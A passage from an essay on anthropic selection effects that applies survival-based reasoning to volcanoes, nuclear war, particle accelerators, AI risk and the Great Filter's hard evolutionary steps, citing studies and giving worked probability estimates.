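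Another commenter, Finnveden, then added a second planet with the same unknown risk. SIA still gives 36%, but SSA gives about 39%, so a small part of the shadow seems to return. Trammell answered that the difference comes from the doomsday argument. SSA had already made the higher risk more probable in the first period, and the survivors still treat their survival as evidence against the higher risk. Finnveden found this convincing.

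They agreed that SSA could probably produce a real shadow if the reference class contained only observers at the same stage of history. With many planets, such a class would leave only the second row of the table, which would favor P = 0.5 by 15 to 1. But neither knew of anyone who had argued for this class, and Finnveden noticed that the 2010 paper never mentions reference classes.

Even that class produces the shadow only if all the planets have the same P. Suppose there are a million planets with P = 0.5 and a million with P = 0.09. After 22 generations, life survives on about two of the first kind and about 153,000 of the second. Nearly every survivor who concluded that their planet was fairly calm would be right. A disaster that follows from the laws of physics might be equally likely everywhere, but the rates of eruptions and impacts should vary because they depend on a planet's geology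 and surroundings.

This also explains how Thomas can be right without contradicting Carter, who argued that life on Earth is no evidence that life is common. A reader of Rose's post asked why, if survival is evidence of safety, we shouldn't conclude that most planets are hospitable. Trammell replied that our survival is evidence only about our own planet. Similarly, the sleeper at the urn knows the colour of the ball in front of them but not the proportion of each colour in the urn.

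Ćirković's 2007 paper was mainly about those other planets. He was responding to the claim that Earth is rare because its catastrophes were frequent enough to make room for new species but never bad enough to end life. He argued that we can't tell from Earth's record whether our planet has had more or fewer catastrophes than usual. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for example, may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun, although it seems to be about twice as old. His conclusion holds despite Thomas's criticism. It also means that natural disasters could be a serious filter elsewhere even if they pose little danger to us.

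In 2022, Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defended the shadow in a different way, arguing that an existing objection based on SIA fails. They imagine a disaster that sterilises a planet and has an even chance of happening in any 100 million years. The Earth would have had only about one chance in 35 trillion of escaping such a disaster for 4.5 billion years. The objection is that, under SIA, we should expect to live on a safer kind of planet, since such planets would have far more survivors. Turchin and his co-authors reply that every habitable planet may share some minimum level of danger, in which case there are no safer planets to live on.

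That answer requires great confidence that the danger is shared. Even if we initially gave the Earth only a one-in-a-million chance of being a safe kind of planet, its survival for 4.5 billion years would raise the odds to 35 million to one in favour of safety.

Even if the danger were real, the disaster would typically be tens of millions of years away. Turchin mainly worries that human activity could set off a disaster that is overdue. Global warming, for example, might push the climate past an unknown threshold into a much hotter state. We can accept a version of this warning without relying on the anthropic shadow. The Earth's record covers only conditions that have occurred, so it is weak evidence about what will happen when people create new ones.

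### Nuclear near misses as a test

Nuclear war is an intermediate case between volcanoes and AI, with a record of about eighty years. *Observer selection effects*, lecture-style notes by Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, models the world as moving at random between levels of international tension. It is equally likely to move towards peace or towards danger, and beyond the most serious level is a nuclear war that leaves no observers. In the histories where war has not yet happened, moves towards peace are more common than moves towards danger, especially in the distant past. Making the model deadlier makes these surviving histories look more peaceful.

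Sandberg also gives a simple estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war. If every value is equally likely at first, 70 years without nuclear war imply a risk of about 1.4%, with a 90% chance that it lies between 0.07% and 4.1%. Sandberg warns that this estimate may be too low because it ignores selection. If Thomas is right, it needs no correction for selection, because a history without war is much more probable in a safe world, even though survivors of a dangerous world would also see a misleadingly peaceful history.

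The nuclear case also differs from the volcano because Jack knew how deadly an eruption was and wanted to know how often one happened, whereas we have a list of crises and want to know how likely each was to end in war. If we start with one imaginary war and one imaginary safe case, as in the earlier table of priors, four crises in 80 years without a war would give a one in six chance of war per crisis, or about 0.8% a year. If historians then discovered another 16 crises, the chance per crisis would fall to one in 22, and the annual risk would be about 1.1%. Having five times as many crises would raise the annual risk by only about a third, because each would seem less likely to have ended in war.

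Details of particular crises can justify a higher estimate. In 1962, American ships trapped a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo near Cuba, and one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, is credited with preventing its use. In 1980, a dropped wrench in Arkansas led to an explosion that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy student, describes both, along with a bomber that crashed in North Carolina in 1961 with two nuclear bombs aboard and a scientific rocket that Russia mistook for a missile in 1995. If each had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of escaping all four was 6.25%.

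The essay argues that such luck needs no further explanation if there are many worlds with different histories. For the sake of argument, it assumes that a nuclear war kills 95% of people and that 95% of worlds have had one by 2020. It gives the share of people who live in a world that has had a war as

Y = AX / (AX + B(1 − X))

where X is the share of worlds that have had a war, A is the average population of those worlds and B is the average population of the others. With these figures, Y is about 49%. Just over half of all people would live in the 5% of worlds that escaped, so we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves in one.

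However, our survival could still be evidence. If only 5% of worlds had had a war, 99.7% of people would live in worlds without one, compared with about half if 95% of worlds had had a war. Finding ourselves in a world without a war therefore favours the safer hypothesis by about 2 to 1. Ordinary reasoning would favour it by 19 to 1, because 95% of worlds would have escaped, rather than 5%. This considerable selection effect comes from counting only people alive now. If we also count the roughly 52 billion people who died earlier, the odds rise to about 17 to 1.

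*Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum discussion, considers whether a selection effect explains why the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. It began with a 2021 podcast in which the estimated risks of individual crises seemed reasonable but their total seemed too high. One contributor objected that many people would survive a nuclear war, so if such wars were likely, we should expect to be living in the aftermath of one. Another replied that survivors would have less time to think about selection effects, and guessed that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in them. That reply also depends on the reference class, since it counts only people who think about selection effects.

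Smaller disasters are a better test because selection can hardly hide them. If one bomb had exploded by accident in North Carolina, nearly everyone in the world would have survived to hear about it. According to *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, there have been thousands of nuclear accidents but never an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil. Selection could explain this only if almost any such explosion would have led to a global war, which the essay assumes in its Arkansas example. Without that assumption, the record is good evidence that weapons accidents rarely cause nuclear explosions. We know less about how often confrontations between governments would escalate, mainly because there have been far fewer confrontations than accidents.

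### Whether the effect reaches AI

Ćirković and colleagues list AI among human-made risks, but they concentrate on natural risks and note that deep history is generally a poor guide to human-made ones. AI does not meet two of their three conditions, because it could not have destroyed our ancestors and nobody estimates its danger by counting past catastrophes in the Earth's record. Their formula corrects estimates based on that record, so it gives no reason to raise estimates of the danger from AI.

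We have also lived alongside AI for too short a time for the dispute to matter much. Suppose AI systems have been able to end civilisation for three years, which is probably an overestimate. If the risk had been 10% a year, we would have had a 73% chance of surviving. Someone who initially thought that risk and a negligible one equally likely should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 42%. If the anthropic shadow cancelled this evidence completely, the probability would stay at 50%. For a nuclear war that nobody could survive, the same comparison over 81 years would change the odds by a factor of about 5,000, so whether survival counts as evidence would matter a great deal.

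Selection can't have hidden lesser AI incidents either, since people survive them and can report them.

Bailey also suggests that people dismiss an AI catastrophe as improbable because they have only films to compare it with. This may be true, but it is a claim about psychology and does not depend on a selection effect.

The anthropic shadow could still affect AI estimates indirectly, through the record of other technologies. Freitas-Groff's estimate based on threatening inventions falls to 0.6% if 81 of them have passed without causing extinction. Had each posed a 5% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1.6% chance of surviving them all, so our survival is strong evidence that most were safer than that. A complete anthropic shadow would make this evidence worthless and leave the estimate at its starting point of 50%. On Thomas's account, the evidence counts in full, but it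 supports a low estimate for AI only to the extent that AI resembles the earlier inventions.

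## What humanity's survival so far says about man-made risk

If our survival is evidence about a danger, we can calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose a danger has a constant rate of m per year. The chance of surviving it for T years is then

e^(−mT)

At a rate of 1% a year, for example, we would have a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, of surviving a century. We can also use the formula to set an upper limit on the rate. If we reject every rate that would have given us less than a 10% chance of surviving the T years so far, the limit is 2.3/T, because e^(−2.3) is about 0.1. If we reject only rates that would have given us less than a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is 13.8/T. Either limit would be ten times lower if we had survived ten times as long.

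### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which Bailey cited to discount natural disasters, used this formula to seek an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. It started with fossils from Ethiopia, which show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and then used longer records.

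| Start of the record | Years | Limit if we reject a survival chance below 10% | Limit if we reject a survival chance below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

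These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. They also don't include prior beliefs about the rate, so someone with strong reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one after seeing the record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether a selection effect could have distorted their result. If species need a long time to develop science, only those with a long past can study their own survival. In the simplest of their four models, science depends on a single chance event that is equally likely in any year. Even if this event usually takes far longer than 200,000 years to occur, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

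The correction is small because a species in a very dangerous world has to develop science quickly or not at all. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year and science takes a million years on average. The few species that succeed will typically do so after about 1,000 years, so a survival record as long as ours would still be surprising.

The correction can be much larger if science requires many steps in sequence, and it is largest if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time were 200,000 years, every species that developed science would find that it had survived at least as long as we have, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who explains our survival by luck on that scale must be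 even more certain that humans could not have developed science early. But the timing of human development varied a great deal. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas, who counts survival as evidence, thinks the limits never needed this correction. Once we include the fact that humans survived long enough to become scientists, the time it takes to develop science affects every value of m equally, so the original limits hold even in the fixed-time model.

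The fate of other species provides a separate check on the limits from the 200,000-year record, because most of them could have died out and we would still be here. The highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite equals a risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. These figures all fit the limits.

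Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepts that natural hazards have probably changed little during human history, but points out that the people facing them have changed greatly. A solar storm would have done little to people without electricity. Baum is also concerned with the collapse of civilisation, which could matter almost as much as extinction if the survivors never recovered. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so the 10% rule excludes only rates of collapse above about 1 in 4,300 a year, and most of that period is weak evidence about today's global economy.

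Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede part of this. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. But they note that the limit still has some use in such cases. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year must explain how modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors.

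### From cosmic rays to particle accelerators

To reassure us about a man-made danger, someone would have to find a record of the same thing happening naturally. Physicists have looked for such a record for particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. They also feared that the collisions could make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, and that this collapse would spread at the speed of light. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions all the time.

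In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit how frequent cosmic catastrophes could be. They don't rely on the Earth's survival because they think selection makes it worthless as evidence. If catastrophes were frequent, they argue, most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They multiply an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours. If it were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance would be below 0.1%.

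They conclude that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven safety report had suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. The annual risk from an accelerator would then be at most 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹².

Tegmark and Bostrom's list of cosmic dangers also includes hostile robots that colonise space. Their limit would apply to robots that destroy planets regardless of what the inhabitants do, but not to the alien AI Bailey imagined, which attacks civilisations when it detects them, because that risk would depend on human activity.

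The physicist Adrian Kent found an error in the argument. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he points out that most catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. Suppose τ is one billion years, and two planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Each needs 4.6 billion years to produce observers. Tegmark and Bostrom's factor makes the older planet e⁴ (about 55) times as likely to have observers. But both planets have to survive for 4.6 billion years, and each has about a 1% chance of doing so. Their formation dates therefore make no difference, and we can't infer anything about τ from the Earth's.

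The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer. A collapse of empty space would destroy existing planets and prevent new ones from forming, so their factor is correct for that danger. For black holes and strangelets that consume only one planet, they cite the other planets of the Solar System, which have all survived. Under the survival formula, seven planets would have had less than a 10% chance of all lasting 4.5 billion years if such a disaster struck each one more than once every 14 billion years on average. For asteroids and exploding stars, astronomers have direct counts. The general argument from formation dates fails, but other evidence gives a limit at least as strong for several of the dangers.

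Thomas would not use formation dates. If survival counts as evidence, 13.7 billion years without a collapse of space in our region rules out values of τ below about 4.5 billion years at the 5% level. This is a tighter limit than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom found.

Kent also objects that the factor of 1,000 depends on assumptions about how strangelets behave. On the most cautious assumptions it could be as low as 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He adds that even 10⁻¹² is not obviously small enough. British policy on nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed people, often a small group, below one in a million a year. Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that an equally strict standard for the whole world's population would require an annual risk well below 10⁻¹⁵, even without counting future generations.

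### How a long record can mislead

The dispute over Brookhaven also shows how easy it is to misread the survival formula. The first version of the laboratory's safety report drew on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray strikes. On cautious assumptions, this put an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk from the collider, which the report called "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit would have meant 600,000 expected deaths.

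Kent suggests that the mistake probably arose because the Moon's survival looks overwhelmingly reassuring if we consider only a collider that is almost certain to produce a dangerous strangelet. In that case, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000). But if the collider had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, we should expect cosmic rays to have produced just one on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore proves that the collider was not almost certain to destroy us, but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. After Kent's criticism, the revised report dropped the reassuring descriptions of its limits and relied on its theoretical arguments.

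The natural record of similar collisions is much stronger for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger accelerator near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, producing as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. By the 10% rule, the Earth's survival alone would limit the risk from one programme to about 1 in 43,000. But the Sun has undergone the equivalent of a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹. If a danger stayed local, most of those stars could have been destroyed without affecting us, so there is no selection effect on their survival.

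The comparison is still inexact because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. A collider smashes two beams head-on, so some of the products may be slow enough to stay. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) addresses this difference by looking at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop such fast-moving products. If the LHC could make black holes that would consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays should have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be billions of years old.

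Even a good argument of this kind might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Ord and colleagues observe that the Brookhaven collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. Kent then found an error in their repair. (Thomas would say that the gap was not there to begin with.)

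### Why the comparison does not extend to AI

Physicists could fill the gaps in the accelerator argument because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions in places where the results could be seen. Nature has produced intelligent animals but, as far as anyone knows, no superintelligent machines. The closest equivalent to the cosmic-ray record would be the fate of other civilisations that had built such machines, but astronomers have found none.

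Both limits exclude AI, either explicitly or by implication. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give no guarantee about dangers that our ancestors did not face.

They nevertheless conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. This comparison may well be right, but its estimate of man-made risk comes from Kennedy's guess and an assumed chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction, not from the low natural rate.

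We could use a limit on natural risk to work out how much of the danger is man-made only if we already knew the total. If the total risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year, a limit of 1 in 14,000 a year on natural risk would mean that natural causes account for at most about 7% of it. If the total were 1 in 100,000 a year, natural causes could account for all of it.

Some people have also used the natural rate as a standard for how much man-made risk to accept. Kent reports that officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an experiment if it was less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid, which has roughly a one in a billion chance of doing so each year. He objects that an existing danger does not justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many others die of natural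 causes.

### The records since 1945 and since ChatGPT

We can still apply the survival formula directly to man-made dangers, but the records are very short. The table uses the 10% rule, and its last column shows our chance of surviving another century if the rate equaled the limit.

| Record | Years | Highest rate that the 10% rule allows | Chance of surviving another century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
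| Modern humans | 200,000 | 0.001% a year | 99.9% |
| Since the first nuclear weapons in 1945 | 81 | 2.8% a year | 6% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 58% a year | Almost none |

A rate of 58% a year means a 44% chance of catastrophe in any year, since 1 − e^(−0.58) is about 0.44. For small rates, the two figures are almost the same. Even this limit relies on the generous assumption that AI could have destroyed us throughout those four years. If only the last year counts, the 10% rule excludes only chances of catastrophe above 90% per year.

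Surviving the past four years is compatible with almost every serious opinion about AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same survey question. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models agreed with one another much more than human experts do, but they learn from overlapping collections of text, so their agreement adds little evidence. A 10% risk spread evenly over the rest of this century is about 0.14% a year. At that rate, we would have had a 99.4% chance of surviving the past four years, and we would need about 1,600 years without a catastrophe to rule the rate out.

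Experts cannot use humanity's survival so far to settle their differences about AI risk either. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

Some statisticians go beyond setting an upper limit and estimate the rate of a failure that has never happened. Baum illustrates this with the formula 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without a failure. It gives about 0.0002% a year for a record of 200,000 years and about 0.4% a year for the 77 years between 1945 and 2022. It would give 8% for the four years since ChatGPT's release, but that figure is high only because the record is short, and it would be the same for a harmless product released that week.

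### When the danger keeps changing

So far we have assumed that the rate is constant. If it varies, we replace mT in the survival formula with the sum of the rates for each year, and a record of survival then limits only their average. This matters little for asteroids, since it would be a strange coincidence if impacts had become more frequent just as civilisation arose. But AI systems change from year to year, so a low average rate in the past may be a poor guide to the future.

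Suppose the yearly rate of AI catastrophe was 0.1% in the first year after ChatGPT's release and has doubled every year since. The rates for the first four years add up to 1.5%, giving us a 98.5% chance of surviving them. The rates for the next four add up to 24%, so we would have about a 21% chance of catastrophe. We would almost certainly not survive the four years after that. Better safeguards could instead make the rate fall, and the first four years would look much the same.

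Economists have begun to model a risk of extinction that changes over time. One scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that this risk rises as AI becomes more advanced and the economy produces more. Faster growth then makes people richer but also brings the danger closer, and a sufficiently risk-averse planner would almost never choose to build such an AI. The four-year record is too short to test the assumption that the risk rises.

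Counting uses of AI instead of years would make the record look much longer, but we should count only conversations with systems at least as capable as the one whose safety is in question. Ellis and colleagues applied the same standard to the LHC. They counted only cosmic rays energetic enough to match it, because stronger collisions could be dangerous even if weaker ones are safe. By the 10% rule, a billion such conversations without a catastrophe would exclude any risk above about two in a billion per conversation, but for a model more capable than any before it, there are no such conversations to count.

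## Whether the improbable steps lie behind us

Every Great Filter argument about AI depends on p_past, the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization as advanced as ours. The lower p_past is, the less we need to assume that such civilizations usually fail later to explain why we haven't detected any others. Researchers have tried to estimate p_past from the dates of events in Earth's history, and they hope to learn more by finding life elsewhere.

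### Carter's coincidence

In 1983, Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. The Earth is nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years. Evolution and the Sun's fuel supply have no obvious connection, so Carter asked how long intelligent life would take to evolve, on average, on a planet that stayed habitable forever. If the average were far below 10 billion years, we would probably find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it were close to 10 billion years, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter concluded that the average is much longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolves. On the few where it does evolve in time, it will often appear late in the planet's habitable period.

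On this view, our ancestors passed through one or more hard steps, evolutionary transitions expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with one die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose that each hard step i happens at a low rate λᵢ once the previous steps are complete. The chance that all n steps have happened by time t is then approximately

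P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

With five hard steps, for example, doubling the time multiplies the chance of finishing by 2⁵, or 32. Now consider only the planets that finish within their habitable span T. The chance that such a planet has finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, and the average time it has left afterwards is

T / (n + 1)

The average gap between one hard step and the next is the same.

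Carter originally took T to be 10 billion years, with 5 billion left, which gives n = 1. Climate models have since suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life in about a billion years. If T is 5.5 billion years and one billion are left, then 5.5 / (n + 1) = 1, so n is 4.5. Carter later used a span of about 6 billion years, considered four to eight steps reasonable, and preferred five, or six if life began on Mars and then travelled here.

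This estimate is imprecise because it comes from a single date. The likelihood of finishing 4.5 billion years into a 5.5-billion-year window is proportional to n × (4.5/5.5)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of steps. It is highest for five steps, but only 2.2 times as high as for one step, and ten steps fit the date as well as two do.

The dates of the intermediate steps provide more evidence. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveys the published lists of candidate steps. The five most popular are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps in 5.5 billion years.

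However, the candidate steps are more evenly spaced than the model predicts. The gaps should vary by about 0.8 billion years around their average, but they vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. This may be because some researchers have used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates, in which case the spacing is poor evidence for the model.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three co-authors, notes that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953 to describe how a tumour appears after several rare mutations. These researchers have confirmed the power law and sometimes use it to infer the number of mutations. They can compare many patients, however, whereas Carter had only one planet to study.

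### One timetable, very different odds

Even if we knew that there were five hard steps, we would not know how hard they were. The rates λᵢ affect how many planets complete all the steps, but they cancel out of the formula for when those planets complete them. On planets that succeed, a step that would take 50 billion years on average takes about as long as one that would take 50 trillion.

Suppose a planet must pass five hard steps to reach our stage, and there are 10¹⁰ suitable planets. If each step takes 55 billion years on average, about 800 planets reach our stage. Since we see no other civilizations, no more than about one in 800 of those planets can go on to expand visibly. If each step takes 550 billion years on average, there is less than a 1% chance that even one planet reaches our stage, and we can infer nothing about the future from seeing no other civilizations. The inhabitants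 of a planet that reached our stage would find almost the same fossil record in both cases.

Some obstacles do not affect the timing of evolution. For example, a planet has only one chance to form with the right mass and composition. Such a "try-once" step can make success a billion times less likely without changing the exponent n. An early filter could therefore be enormous even if Carter was wrong about every evolutionary step.

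### What life's early start can show

Life seems to have begun soon after the Earth became habitable, which suggests that it begins easily. But if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have observers. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner measured how much evidence remains after allowing for this selection effect, in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*.

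They assumed that life begins at a constant rate λ per billion years. Call the time from when the Earth became habitable to the first evidence of life Δt₁, and the longest that life could have waited and still left time for us Δt₂. The likelihood of the early start is

(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

If λ is very high, this probability is 1. If λ is very low, it is Δt₁/Δt₂, because a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any point in the time allowed. The early start can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁.

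| Scenario | Life appeared within | It could have waited | Greatest support for a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 800 million years | 900 million years | 1.1 to 1 |
| Optimistic | 200 million years | 3 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| Hypothetical | 10 million years | 3 billion years | 300 to 1 |

Spiegel and Turner knew of no direct evidence for the last scenario. They tried three priors on the optimistic one. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely strongly favours high rates, and one that treats all average waiting times as equally likely strongly favours low rates. The evidence hardly changed either of these priors. The third prior spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from a thousandth of an origin per billion years to a thousand. With it, the evidence left a 12% chance that the rate is below one per billion years. If we extend that prior down to 10⁻²² per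 billion years, roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, the same formula gives nearly 40%.

An earlier, more optimistic estimate shows how easily a prior can be mistaken for a finding. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life begins on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Brewer objected that they had treated every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. That assumption gives only a 1% chance that the fraction is below 1%, the range that matters for an early filter, even though it sounds neutral.

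Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, removed one of the arbitrary choices. Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve, but Kipping estimated that rate together with the rate at which life begins. Both events had to fit within a habitable span T of 5.3 billion years. Kipping compared the extreme cases, in which each process is either very fast or very slow. Intelligence cannot be very fast, since it took about 4 billion years here. If it is very slow, the odds in favour of life beginning quickly are approximately

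T / (2 × time to the first evidence of life)

If intelligence evolves faster than that, the odds are higher, so this figure is a minimum. It does not depend on the prior for either rate, and it allows for the selection effect that Whitmire tried to argue away.

The strength of the evidence that life starts rapidly on Earth-like planets depends mainly on which traces of early life one accepts. In 2020, Kipping calculated odds of 2.8 to 1 in favor of a rapid start using undisputed microfossils 3.465 billion years old, and 8.7 to 1 using disputed carbon deposits 4.1 billion years old. Geneticists have since estimated that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived 4.2 billion years ago. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) calculates that this estimate raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for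 strong evidence.

For someone who started with even odds, 13 to 1 means a 93% chance that life begins quickly on a planet like the early Earth. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 12%. Someone who started at one in a million would still think it very unlikely. This is consistent with the work of Brewer and colleagues, who used full indexical conditioning and concluded that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. Kipping adds that planets with the early Earth's conditions may be rare, which would also be an early filter.

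Finding older traces of life on Earth may add little to our knowledge of the rate at which life arises. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, compared such finds with laboratory experiments and surveys of other planets as ways to learn this rate. Once the earliest known life is older than even the fastest plausible rate would require, even older traces provide almost no information. Surveying other planets is the most direct method.

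An easy origin of life would not by itself mean that the filter lies ahead of us, because several other steps lie between the first cells and us. Kipping's 2020 analysis treated these steps as one process and gave odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted.

### Whether the later steps were hard at all

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) applies a simplified Bayesian model to the dates of several transitions, including the origin of complex cells and of sexual reproduction. Its priors are meant to assume as little as possible. It finds that the expected times for these transitions probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude", which would put much or all of the filter behind us. But in Carter's model, the dates would be almost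 the same whether a step's expected time were ten times the Earth's lifetime or a trillion times. The dates can therefore suggest that a step was hard, but any estimate of how hard it was beyond that point must come largely from the prior.

Mills and colleagues dispute Carter's premise that, if intelligence evolves easily, there was no particular reason for our arrival to be delayed. They argue that the Earth was unfit for us for most of its history, mainly because the air held too little oxygen.

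| Candidate step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | Share of Earth's history before there was reliably enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | About 52% |
| Animals | Disputed, perhaps 0.1% to 1% | At least 52% |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | About 91% |

The figure for humans comes from the highest permanent settlements. Fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level, so industrial civilisation could not have arisen much earlier either.

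This changes the result of Carter's calculation. If the Earth has been suitable for humans for only 400 million years and will remain so for another billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through a span of 1.4 billion years. Then 1.4 / (n + 1) = 1, so n is 0.4, and our arrival date is no longer evidence of any hard steps.

Carter considered this objection in 2007 and answered that living things produced the oxygen, so the wait for it is part of the evolutionary process that the model describes. The rise of oxygen might itself be a hard step or the direct result of one. Mills and colleagues respond that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen was bound to accumulate, whether that took about 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. They concede that if the accumulation was not inevitable, a version of the hard-steps model based on geology would survive.

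The other main reason to think the steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first organisms to take a step may have prevented others from repeating it, by occupying all the available space or changing the environment. Early life, for example, eventually filled the air with oxygen, which would have destroyed the conditions in which life began. Or a step may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. One study estimated that life could have started at least ten times and left a single surviving lineage.

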